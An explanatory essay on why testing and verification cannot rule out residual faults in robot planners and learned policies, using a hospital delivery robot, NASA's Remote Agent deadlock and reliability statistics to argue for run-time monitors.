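# Trusting Autonomous Robot Planners with Residual Faults: The Limits of Verification and the Case for Run-Time Monitors

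## Planners, learned policies and residual faults

An autonomous robot chooses its actions based on what its sensors detect and what its operators have asked for. Some robots use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. Others use a learned policy, a trained model (usually a neural network) that maps observations directly to actions. Both enter service with residual faults, which are defects that developers introduced by accident and did not find before the robot started work. Testing catches many defects but not all. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judged testing and simulation alone insufficient to ensure that such robots are correct.

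A planner composes a new plan for each request, and the robot starts acting on it before anyone has read it. The developer has to decide in advance whether to allow this, without having seen the plans.

### A delivery robot at work

Hospital delivery is a useful example because the job is easy to describe and robots already do it. Diligent Robotics says it has supplied nearly 100 of its 300-pound Moxi robots to more than 25 American hospital systems, and that they have completed over 1.3 million tasks (Proof News, *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, 2026).

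Engineers at the University of Tartu ran a robot in the city's hospital that carried blood samples from an intensive care unit to the laboratory, and described it in *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022). The robot left the unit through two semi-automated doors with a buffer zone between them, then followed a narrow, busy hallway to the laboratory.

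Four pieces of software handle the trip. Perception turns laser and camera readings into a position on a map and a list of nearby obstacles. The planner works out the order of actions: wait for the nurse to load the samples, open the first door, cross, open the second, and so on. The executive carries out the plan. It starts each action, sends the request to the door, waits for confirmation and reacts when something fails. Motion control converts "go to the waiting point" into wheel speeds and steers around people. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004), in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, describe much the same arrangement, with decisional, executive and functional layers, and call it the one developers most often use for complex autonomous systems.

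The robot at Tartu followed a fixed procedure of thirteen steps, from the button press in the unit to the robot's return, instead of using a planner. If the hospital wanted several robots, more destinations and sensible behaviour when a door is out of order, writing a procedure for every combination would soon become impractical, and the developer would install a planner.

### What a planner consists of

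A planner needs a domain model, a description of its world that lists the actions available to the robot and the conditions, effects, durations and resources of each. Developers commonly write this model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) explains that PDDL separates the reusable domain from the particular problem, which consists of the objects, the initial state and the goal. In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025), for example, a robot that fetches medicine has actions for navigating, collecting and checking items, and delivering them. The delivery actions become available only when all the required conditions hold.

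Early versions of PDDL treated actions as instantaneous. Fox and Long added actions that take time in 2003, in *PDDL2.1*. With their extension, the delivery robot's passage through the outer door, which is a fire door, might look like this:

```
(:durative-action cross-fire-door
  :parameters (?r - robot ?d - door ?a ?b - place)
  :duration (= ?duration 7)
  :condition (and (at start (robot-at ?r ?a))
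                  (at start (> (battery ?r) 10))
                  (over all (connects ?d ?a ?b))
                  (over all (open ?d)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (robot-at ?r ?a)))
               (at end (robot-at ?r ?b))
               (at end (decrease (battery ?r) 0.1))))
```

The crossing takes seven seconds. It can begin only if the robot is at place *a* with more than 10 percent of its charge, roughly the level at which the fleet manager in *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot* (Dei, Gandah and colleagues, 2026) sends a robot back to its charger. The door must stay open throughout, although strictly the "over all" condition excludes the first and last instants (*Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty*, 2019). Once the action starts, the robot is no longer at *a*, and when it ends, the robot is at *b* with slightly less charge.

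The crossing takes about seven seconds because the robot travels six metres, from 3 metres short of the door to 3 metres beyond it, measured from its front. At 0.9 metres per second, the robot speed that Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) assumed in a simulation in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, this takes 6.7 seconds. A separate action opens the door for 12 seconds, after which it closes by itself. The planner has to fit the crossing inside that opening, which is easily long enough. The distances and the door's timing are invented for the example.

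Even a correct model of this sort is a simplification. In PDDL2.1, a condition applies at the start of an action, at its end or throughout. *The Case for Durative Actions* (2011) objects that complex systems also need conditions that apply over chosen intervals within an action. For example, the robot needs the door open only while its body is in the doorway, but the modeller must either require the door to stay open for longer than that or split the crossing into smaller actions.

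Given a domain and a problem, the search procedure tries sequences of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10<sup>13</sup> possible thirteen-step plans, far too many to examine. Planners therefore use heuristics, rules that estimate how far a state is from the goal and steer the search towards promising sequences. Lussier and colleagues note that, to gain speed, developers sometimes give up soundness (every conclusion is true under the system's assumptions) or completeness (the planner will eventually find a plan if there is one).

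Any of these parts can contain a fault, though probably not with equal likelihood. Many projects use and test the same search procedure, whereas a domain model describes one robot in one building and may have a single author. That author may now be a machine-learning model. *UniPlan* (2026) uses a vision-language model, instructed not to invent new manipulation actions, to reduce a reference domain to what a task needs. One setting determines whether the finished domain includes doors, and if it were wrong, the planner could treat every doorway as open.

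### What a learned policy leaves unwritten

A learned policy has no file that lists the seven seconds. For a small problem, a policy can be a table that gives, as Lussier and colleagues describe it, the best action for each possible state. Camera images have too many possible values for a table, so a neural network computes the action instead, using numerical weights set during training. How long the robot takes to pass a door, and whether it waits for the door to open fully, depend on all those weights together and on the training examples. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions, are recent policies of this kind.

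The difference between rule-based planners and learned policies matters most when something goes wrong. Siwek and Świetlicka built their dispatcher, the program that assigns each delivery to a robot or a human porter, from explicit rules. An engineer can therefore trace every assignment to the state of the hospital and a written condition, and anyone who dislikes the decision can change that condition. Developers usually repair a neural network by collecting more examples and retraining it. They then have to retest behaviour that used to be fine, because the new weights may have changed it.

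Planners have a real advantage over learned policies in that a developer can read the domain model. This advantage is easy to overrate, since the developer may still miss an error in the model.

### From a wrong number to a blocked door

The duration in the example is such a line. Seven seconds is right for an empty corridor, but during the day, when people are close by, motion control slows the robot to 0.3 metres per second. The same six metres then take 20 seconds, while the door still closes after 12.

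By then the front of the robot has covered 3.6 metres. If the robot is a metre long, it is standing across the threshold. Motion control stops the wheels because the closing door is too near, the door's sensor stops the door because something is in the way, and neither moves again. The executive reports a failed crossing and requests a new plan. But in the domain model the robot has left *a* and has not arrived at *b*, so it has no location and no movement is available to it. The medicine-fetching domain in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* includes a branch for correcting a wrong item. The crossing action has nothing comparable for a crossing that stops halfway.

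A robot stuck in a doorway is more dangerous if the door is a fire door, because the robot keeps it from closing to hold back smoke and flames. The robot would also fail to meet the expectations of California's hospital building regulator, which Timmins (2023) sets out in *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals*: a robot cart must not keep fire doors from closing completely, and any delay in closing to let a cart pass should not exceed 10 seconds after smoke detection, or 20 seconds where the smoke detectors are closer together.

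*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. In the example, the number 7 is the fault. The error is the plan in the robot's memory, which includes a crossing that cannot fit the opening. The failure is the robot's halt in the doorway. The search procedure worked correctly. Every condition in the plan holds according to the domain model, and the plan is infeasible only in the actual corridor.

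The fault can go unnoticed for a long time. At three in the morning the robot does cross in 6.7 seconds, so the number produces no error, and Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant. Even an active fault may not lead to a failure, since a passing nurse may hold the door. They also observe that most residual faults in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that they appear only under rare combinations of internal state and outside events, which testers find hard to reproduce. Here the combination is a busy corridor, a route through this door and nobody there to help.

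The chain also continues from one component to the next. A planner failure is an external fault for the executive, and the robot's failure is in turn a fault for the building's fire protection. Lussier and colleagues use "robustness" for coping with an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle, and "fault tolerance" for coping with faults in the system's own resources, including its software. By this distinction, the people in the corridor are not a fault, and a robot that slows down for them is robust. The fault is in its domain model, which does not allow for the slowing.

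### Four means of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues group the remedies under four headings, and the door shows what each can contribute.

Fault prevention keeps the wrong number out of the domain model, for instance by requiring developers to time every crossing at several times of day. Fault removal finds and corrects the number once it is there. The Tartu engineers recommend testing in simulation, then in a physically similar place and finally in the hospital, which gives developers three opportunities to detect a slow crossing.

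Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what effects they will have. Field trials supply some of the data. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes work by Schulze and colleagues in which a transport robot that opened closed doors and rode elevators completed 88.6 percent of 79 runs at one site and 80.0 percent of 40 at another. Nine runs failed at the first site and eight at the second. These percentages give a hospital some idea of how often staff would have to step in, but they do not show how often failures are dangerous or whether a failure came from a planning fault or a slipping gripper.

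Finally, fault tolerance avoids a failure even though the fault is present and active. A robot that noticed the crossing was running late and backed out before the door closed would tolerate the wrong duration, even if nobody had corrected it.

Fault tolerance is needed only if some faults remain after fault removal. Avižienis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this: testers cannot find every fault, a correction may introduce a new one, and off-the-shelf components usually contain faults. For robots, *Fault tolerant planning* starts from the position that neither formal verification nor intensive testing can yet guarantee that all residual development faults are eliminated, and it proposes remedies for faults in planning models and heuristics.

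### Correct according to what?

Removing a fault requires a standard for recognising it. Verification shows, by test, analysis or proof, that a system meets its written specification, while validation shows that the specification describes what people need. If the delivery robot's specification requires every crossing to finish while the door is open, verification might expose the seven seconds, but if it requires only that plans satisfy the domain model, the faulty plan will pass verification.

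Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation shows that software can follow its rules and still leave a service slightly worse. Their dispatcher sent a robot only when its written conditions were met, including enough spare time before the deadline and not too much demand on the elevators. Yet with two robots in service, the share of late or incomplete requests was 0.37 percentage points higher than with human porters alone (95 percent interval 0.26 to 0.49). Supporting the robots also took 56.4 minutes of staff time per day for every 100 beds. The result depends on assumed staffing and deadlines, so it can't be generalized to all hospital robots.

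Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be explicit, unthinking or even unwilling. A nurse who puts samples in the robot because there is no other way to send them trusts it in this sense, even if she doubts it. Dependability, by contrast, is the ability to deliver service that can *justifiably* be trusted, and the justification has to come from evidence about how often and how badly the system fails. An intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital near Seattle told Proof News that she and her colleagues would not give Moxi their blood draws because it got lost between floors. Their distrust had some evidence behind it, since they had seen this happen. The maker's figure of 1.3 million completed tasks may encourage trust, but without the number of attempts it does not yield a failure rate, let alone a rate of dangerous failures.

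For a planner or a learned policy, this evidence is hard to get. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues reported that specialists considered it infeasible, or not meaningful, to quantify safety with respect to accidental development faults. They also wrote that the extent to which one system lacks the means to tolerate another's failures is a measure of its trust in that system. By this measure, a hospital that lets the planner drive the robot without any checks is, intentionally or not, trusting the planner completely.

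A check on the fire door could be a simple comparison. The robot has to travel 4 metres before its rear end clears the threshold, which takes 13.3 seconds at 0.3 metres per second. The door will stay open for only 12 seconds, so the robot should not enter. A developer could test that comparison exhaustively, or prove it correct, even if the planner remains as doubtful as before. Run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified behaviour, applies this idea to the whole robot. The comparison still needs accurate readings of the robot's speed and the door, and it guards against only the danger that somebody anticipated. The open questions are whether something built around the planner can be shown to be correct if the planner cannot, and whether that would be enough to let the robot operate.

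## Faults that survive testing in planners

A hospital could test its delivery robot for months and still put it into service with the wrong crossing time. Faults can go unnoticed in this way in several parts of planning software, and NASA left an unusually complete record of them. In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, an experimental spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. The Remote Agent had a planner, an executive and a component for diagnosing failures. It made plans on board and carried them out without anyone reading them first. Its developers later published counts of the defects they found and an account of one they missed.

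### Where planners go wrong

According to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000), a planner can fail either by producing an incorrect plan or by running out of time without producing one.

Incorrect plans often come from the domain model. In their introduction to the papers of a *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) report that most errors turn up in the models. A model can be inaccurate, as with the seven-second crossing. It can also be incomplete, for example if it omits the fact that the outer door locks at night, or inconsistent, if two of its conditions can never both hold.

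Tests miss faults in a planner's model when the tester shares the modeller's assumptions. Someone who believes that a crossing takes seven seconds will build a simulator in which it takes seven seconds, and every test will pass. This happened with the Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that testers assumed the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but actual turns could take over an hour.

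The search procedure can also be faulty. Smith and colleagues count 193 defects in the planner, of which 57 were in the planning engine and 52 in its interfaces with other software. This engine was about to fly for the first time, so an engine that many projects already share should have fewer defects.

A poor heuristic is harder to recognise as a fault, because the plans are still correct according to the domain model. The search explores the wrong options first, so it takes longer or returns a worse plan. Suppose the delivery robot's heuristic measures the straight-line distance to the laboratory and ignores doors. It works well until one door is out of order, and then the search spends most of its time on routes that lead up to that door. A tester who sees a valid plan arrive within the time limit has no reason to suspect the heuristic.

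Even with a good heuristic, there are so many candidate plans that the planner will always run out of time on some problems that have a solution. Smith and colleagues therefore aimed to show only that it would find a plan for all the most likely problems and a high proportion of the rest. This is hard to show because a small change in the request can turn an easy problem into a hard one, and a tester cannot tell whether a problem is hard by looking at the request.

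The executive has faults of a different kind because it does several things at once. It may be waiting for confirmation that a door is open while it monitors the battery and checks for a new plan. A fault may appear only when one piece of code runs before another, and their order can vary between runs of the same test. Testing the executive separately does not solve the problem. *SETA* (2026) explains that in systems with several AI components, tests of single components miss faults that arise when the components interact, and tests of the whole system reveal a failure but not which component caused it.

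### Judging a plan without an answer key

A test is of little use unless the tester can tell whether the result is right. Software engineers call a method for judging the result a "test oracle" and the lack of one the "oracle problem". For a payroll program, the oracle can be a list of correct amounts, but a planner has no such list because a single request may have thousands of acceptable plans, and the tester may not know any of them in advance.

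Testers can check each plan against a set of rules, which is much easier than planning because the checker does not have to search. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, describe a tool that translated the more than 200 timing constraints of the Remote Agent's domain model into database queries and ran them on each plan. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and the team checked thousands of test cases.

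These rules came from the domain model, however, so the checker could show only that the planner had obeyed its model. Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating a model against itself. They wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft experts to review them in English translation. For the delivery robot, an independent requirement of this sort would expose the seven-second crossing only if its author had thought about busy corridors. (Developers can also run a checker of this kind in service, before the robot acts on a plan.)

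A rule checker also cannot detect when a plan is needlessly long. Metamorphic testing sometimes can, by comparing the results of two related tests. A tester may not know the shortest route from the ward to the laboratory but does know that closing a corridor cannot make it shorter. If the planner returns a route of 80 metres with the corridor open and 70 metres with it closed, the first route was not the shortest. The rule that connects the two tests is called a metamorphic relation.

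Researchers have used this method on software similar to the running example. *Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (2024) applies it to the program Panasonic uses to assign orders to a fleet of delivery robots in Fujisawa, Japan. *MET-MAPF* proposes ten relations for planners that route many robots through a shared space, because a path that reaches the destination without a collision is still inadequate if it is unnecessarily long.

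Planners of this last type still have many undiscovered faults. In *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi-Agent Path Finding Algorithms*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automatically altered maps and robot positions and ran four recent planners on the results. With 100 robots on a map of 128 by 128 cells, they found more than 400 cases for each planner in which the solution was over 25 percent worse than it could have been. They also found 37 solvable scenarios for which one of the planners, LaCAM*, had no solution after 30 seconds. A fleet operator would quickly notice when a planner returned no solution, but might use inefficient solutions for years without noticing.

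A learned policy can fail in situations where no policy could have succeeded, such as when a trolley rolls into the robot from behind. *Debugging a Policy* therefore counts a situation as a bug only if some other policy would have done better in it. Deciding this is as hard as finding the best plan, according to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, which compares pairs of situations instead. If the policy does worse in the easier situation, it has a bug in that situation.

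In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four trained models that steer a simulated household robot using camera images and a written instruction. They changed each task by sending the robot towards a different object first, replacing one action halfway through, narrowing the camera's field of view, or altering the materials and lighting of the rooms. None of these changes should make the task quicker, but the robot needed fewer steps after the change in 31.9 percent of cases on average, ranging from 15.7 to 50.3 percent depending on the model and the type of change. In one case, the robot took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when it had to head for another object first. In another, it took 149 steps to reach a bed in a bright room and 44 in a dimmer one.

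These figures need some caution because the robots were searching homes whose layout they did not know, and a detour may have led one of them past the right door by chance. The shorter path proves that the first one was not the shortest, but a sensible robot might still have chosen the first with the information it had at the time. The result for lighting is more worrying, because lighting does not affect which route is best, and the lighting in a hospital corridor changes every evening.

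Metamorphic testing also cannot detect a planner that is consistently wrong. For example, if the delivery robot's planner assumes that every corridor takes seven seconds to cross, it still satisfies the reasonable relation that a busier corridor never makes the crossing quicker.

### Testing the Remote Agent on the ground

The Remote Agent's developers could not test everything on realistic equipment. The best testbeds were in heavy demand and ran no faster than real time, and the team ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore ran many tests on cheap simulators and few on expensive hardware.

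| Testbed | Equipment | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Babybed" and "radbed" | The team's own simulators, with an ordinary or a flight processor | Many normal and faulty situations |
| "Papabed" | Flight processor and the mission's official simulators | Six of the likeliest and most serious faulty situations |
| "Hotbench" and "testbed" | Flight computers, connected to spare flight hardware where feasible | Normal operation, timing, and the spacecraft's health and safety |

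On the cheapest machines, the team tried about 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting state, and hundreds of likely equipment failures. A full round took about a week of computer time, and the team repeated it after each major release. Nayak and colleagues report that they found and corrected more than 800 bugs in six months. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give a much lower figure of 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months, presumably because they counted differently. By either count, the team found most of the bugs on the low-fidelity machines and none in the six tests on the papabed.

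Choosing the tests was harder than running them. Smith and colleagues described each planning problem by twenty parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the duration of a turn. They tried only a few values of each, but these can still combine in about 30 billion ways, ignoring the combinations that the mission ruled out. In one set of tests they changed a single parameter at a time from a baseline that worked. In another they used pairwise testing, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. The first set exposed 104 defects, and the second exposed 25 more. In 12 of those 25, the planner found no plan in time, which suggests that these failures depend more on combinations of values than incorrect plans do.

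Pairwise tests can still miss a fault that needs three values at once. The delivery robot shows why. At 0.9 metres per second its rear end clears the threshold after 4.4 seconds, which leaves 7.6 seconds of the door's 12 to spare. Suppose that three things can use up the spare time: the door's confirmation that it is open, the robot's turn to face it, and a pause for a passer-by. Each takes either 1 or 3 seconds. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

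| Test | Confirmation | Turn | Pause | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 3 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 3 s | 1 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 3 s | 3 s | 1 s | 7 s |

The robot passes all four tests, but with three long delays it would need 9 seconds and the door would close on it. A different pairwise set of four would have included that case, so whether pairwise testing finds the fault is partly luck.

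The Remote Agent's planner had a fault like this. The fault depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next opportunity to photograph asteroids for navigation, and the duration of the turn from the engine's direction to the first asteroid. The testers would have known which values to try from a single equation relating the three, but they generated their tests without analysing the domain model, and pairwise testing did not find the fault. The team found it by chance while integrating the software.

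In early March 1999, the mission's managers told the team to leave the camera on and run the engine for only about 12 hours, so the team compressed a six-day scenario into two days. The longer schedule had gaps between activities that the planner could use to fit everything in. With the shorter one, it had to keep undoing earlier choices and trying others, which took much longer. That year, developers submitted 22 change requests for the planner after finding new problems outside the formal tests. In most cases, the planner was working correctly but could not finish within its time limit.

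By then it was too late to redo the whole test programme. Running and analysing 289 cases took about six work-weeks. The runs took only a tenth of a week, and people spent the rest updating the tests, working out why cases had failed and handling bug reports. The team concentrated on the one thing it could not control, which was when a failure might force the planner to make a new plan. The developers used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 boundary times at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests at, near and between those times and found two new bugs. The analysis also showed that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5 percent of possible start times, or about 14 minutes in two days.

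This was an efficient use of 88 tests. With random start times, the team would have had only about a 36 percent chance of hitting the bad half percent even once. But the method depends on people who know the model well, and Nayak and colleagues had not automated it, though they hoped somebody would.

The developers prepared a procedure in case the planner failed, and accepted the remaining risk. They had been accepting more and more known faults as the experiment approached. From January 1999 a board had to approve every correction, and it rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Each correction would have produced a program that nobody had fully tested, so the board often preferred to leave the fault in place and choose scenarios that avoided it. Some residual faults therefore remain because someone reasonably decided not to correct them.

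### A deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. on May 17. The planner's first search took a different course from the search run on the ground, which alarmed the team until it discovered that the spacecraft had a different version of the file listing the asteroids. The plan was correct, and Nayak and colleagues rightly count this as a success for the planner, but the different file also meant that the team had rehearsed a slightly different problem from the one the planner had to solve.

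At about seven the next morning, the engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then ended the experiment, and by late afternoon they had found the cause.

The executive consisted of several threads, sequences of instructions that take turns on the same processor. One of them ran a loop that Havelund and colleagues reproduce in anonymised form. In simplified notation it looks like this:

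```
repeat forever:
    if count == event1.count:    (nothing new has happened)
        wait for event1          (sleep until the next signal)
    count = event1.count
    signal event2                (wake the other thread)
```

The counter goes up each time event 1 occurs. By comparing it with the number it remembers, the thread can tell whether it has missed something while it was busy, and it should go to sleep only if it has not. The comparison and the wait are separate instructions, however, and another thread can run between them:

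1. The first thread compares the numbers, finds them equal and is about to go to sleep.
2. The processor switches to the second thread, which signals event 1. The counter goes up, but as no thread is asleep yet, the signal wakes nobody.
3. The second thread goes to sleep until it receives event 2.
4. The first thread continues from where it stopped. It has already made its comparison, so it does not look at the counter again, and goes to sleep as well.

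Each thread now waits for a signal that only the other can send, so the two are deadlocked. To prevent this, the programmer should have put the comparison and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

The gap between the two instructions is so short that another thread rarely runs in it. Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, told the journalist John McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. These runs were weaker evidence than their number suggests because testers did not control the order in which the threads ran. That order depends on the operating system and whatever else the processor is doing. If conditions on a testbed rarely let the second thread run between the two instructions, repeating the test there adds little evidence, and conditions on the spacecraft may be different.

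The team quickly wrote a patch, as well as a new six-hour scenario to meet its remaining objectives, and tested both overnight. The mission's managers approved the scenario but refused to upload the patch. They did not think one night of testing was enough, and from experience on the ground they considered a second deadlock in six hours very unlikely. The team also had a procedure for achieving most of the objectives if one occurred.

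Their estimate is open to question, since the same ground experience had not led them to expect the first deadlock. The decision still seems right, because a mistake in a new critical section can cause another deadlock, and the team now knew the old fault and how to deal with it. As a further safeguard, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection would disable the Remote Agent completely. On Friday the executive ran without another deadlock, and the experiment met all its remaining objectives.

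### What model checking found, and what it cost

Two years before the flight, another group at NASA had found the same mistake elsewhere in the executive. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues examined part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every state a system can reach, including every order in which its threads can run, and reports any sequence of steps that violates a stated property. It therefore also checks the unlucky timing that thousands of ground runs never produced.

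SPIN does not accept Lisp, the language of the Remote Agent, so the engineers wrote a model of the program by hand. They reduced about 3,000 lines to 500, kept the operations by which tasks reserve parts of the spacecraft, and limited the number of tasks to keep the number of states manageable. They then stated two properties, that a task must release all its reservations before it ends and that tasks must end if a condition they depend on stops holding.

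Trying to verify these properties exposed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program repeat some work. The first four arose because threads could interrupt each other at unexpected points, and the developers acknowledged that they would probably not have found them by testing. One was a comparison followed by an unprotected wait, as in the flight bug, and Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section.

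SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the model, in at most 20 seconds. But writing the model for part of one component took about 12 person-weeks, and the verification work took about another week. To reduce this effort, the group developed Java PathFinder, which automatically translates Java programs into SPIN's notation.

The group tried model checking on the weekend after the deadlock. Some members read the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled this part in Java without knowing where the suspected error was. The model checker reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight. This is a good result, but the group already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The group also had to translate the Lisp by hand.

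The researchers acknowledge limits to the proof. They simplified the program informally, without showing that the model preserved every error, so a property that holds in the model may fail in the real code, although the errors they found were all real. They also checked only the executive, and model checking its threads does not show that a turn takes 20 minutes or that the planner will finish in time.

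The 1997 study also did not protect the code that failed, because the developers wrote the faulty loop after the study had ended. The group was evaluating the method, and it had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The developers knew about the first error but made it again, so a hospital that relies on a proof of its robot's executive would need to repeat the verification whenever the supplier changes the code.

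## How much failure-free operation would justify trust

The Remote Agent ran about 3,000 times on the ground without the deadlock that stopped it in flight. A hospital with a delivery robot needs to know how much failure-free operation would justify relying on the robot. The answer is simple if dangerous failures occur at random and at a constant average rate.

Let *p* be the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that the hospital would accept. A robot that fails at exactly this rate has a chance of e<sup>−pt</sup> of running for *t* hours without a dangerous failure. The hospital wants a robot this bad or worse to have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. Setting e<sup>−pt</sup> = 0.05 gives *pt* = 3.0, so the test must last about 3/*p* hours. If the robot completes the test without a dangerous failure, the hospital can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate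 is below *p*.

| Claimed rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One robot, day and night | 100 robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>−3</sup> | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| Below 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days |
| Below 10<sup>−9</sup> | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The strictest of these rates comes from aviation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that civil airliners must have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They calculate that a system at this limit would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

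A hospital robot can probably have a less strict limit, but 10<sup>−5</sup> dangerous failures per hour is not very strict. At that rate, 100 robots working day and night would have about nine dangerous failures a year. To show that the 100 robots together have fewer than one in ten years, the hospital would have to run them all for 30 years without one.

The robot must also be considerably more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is half of *p*, it has only a 22 percent chance. One failure need not end the test, but it raises the required time from 3/*p* to 4.7/*p* hours, provided nobody changes the software in response.

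### Repairs and duplicate programs

Engineers have looked for ways to reach high confidence with less testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main candidates and rejected them.

One candidate is a reliability-growth model. Testers run the program until it fails, repair it and run it again, and the model uses the lengthening intervals between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. They calculated that, if this trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program had a one-in-a-billion chance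 of failing in a ten-hour flight. The last bug would take an average of 340,000 years to cause a failure. The match with the table is a coincidence, since this requirement is ten times stricter and the calculation is different. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. They accept that growth models often give accurate predictions, but only for modest reliability.

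The other candidate is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour, and testers only had to establish the one-in-a-million rate for each version.

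The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that otherwise the same three versions could fail together with a probability of up to about 10<sup>−2</sup> in an hour. The only way to check for independence is to count how often two versions fail together, and the 3/*p* bound applies to those joint failures too. If they happened once in ten million hours, a team that tested for 100 years would most likely not see one.

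There is also evidence that versions do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to inputs that are difficult for everybody. A busy corridor would be such an input for the delivery robot, particularly if all the teams received a specification that said crossings take seven seconds.

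Voting still helped in that experiment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a later analysis of the same data in which three voting versions were five to nine times more reliable than one. That improvement is useful, but much smaller than a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Starting from ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that the robot will work tomorrow, which the 3/*p* bound does not give. An observer starts with a prior (a set of beliefs about the failure rate) and revises it using the test results.

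To represent an observer who knows nothing, they use a flat prior, which gives every possible failure rate λ the same weight. A robot with rate λ has a chance of e<sup>−λt</sup> of surviving a test of *t* hours, so after a successful test the weight of each rate is proportional to e<sup>−λt</sup>. Multiplying by *t* makes the weights add up to one. The chance of surviving another *s* hours is e<sup>−λs</sup> for any given rate, and averaging over all the rates gives

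∫ *t* e<sup>−λt</sup> e<sup>−λs</sup> dλ = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the result is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should assign a 99 percent chance to another 10 hours without failure, a 50 percent chance to another 1,000 and a 9 percent chance to another 10,000. A test therefore supports confident predictions only for periods much shorter than the test, but a hospital wants to run the robot for much longer than the test lasted. The flat prior also reproduces the earlier bound, since the probability that the rate exceeds 3/*t* after *t* hours without failure is 5 percent.

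The prior treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as just as likely as one between 0 and 1. No engineer believes that, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that the prior is unrealistic. They therefore also worked out what an observer would have to believe before 1,000 hours of testing to conclude afterward that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46 percent, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

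Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier. They also corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 10<sup>−4</sup>, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

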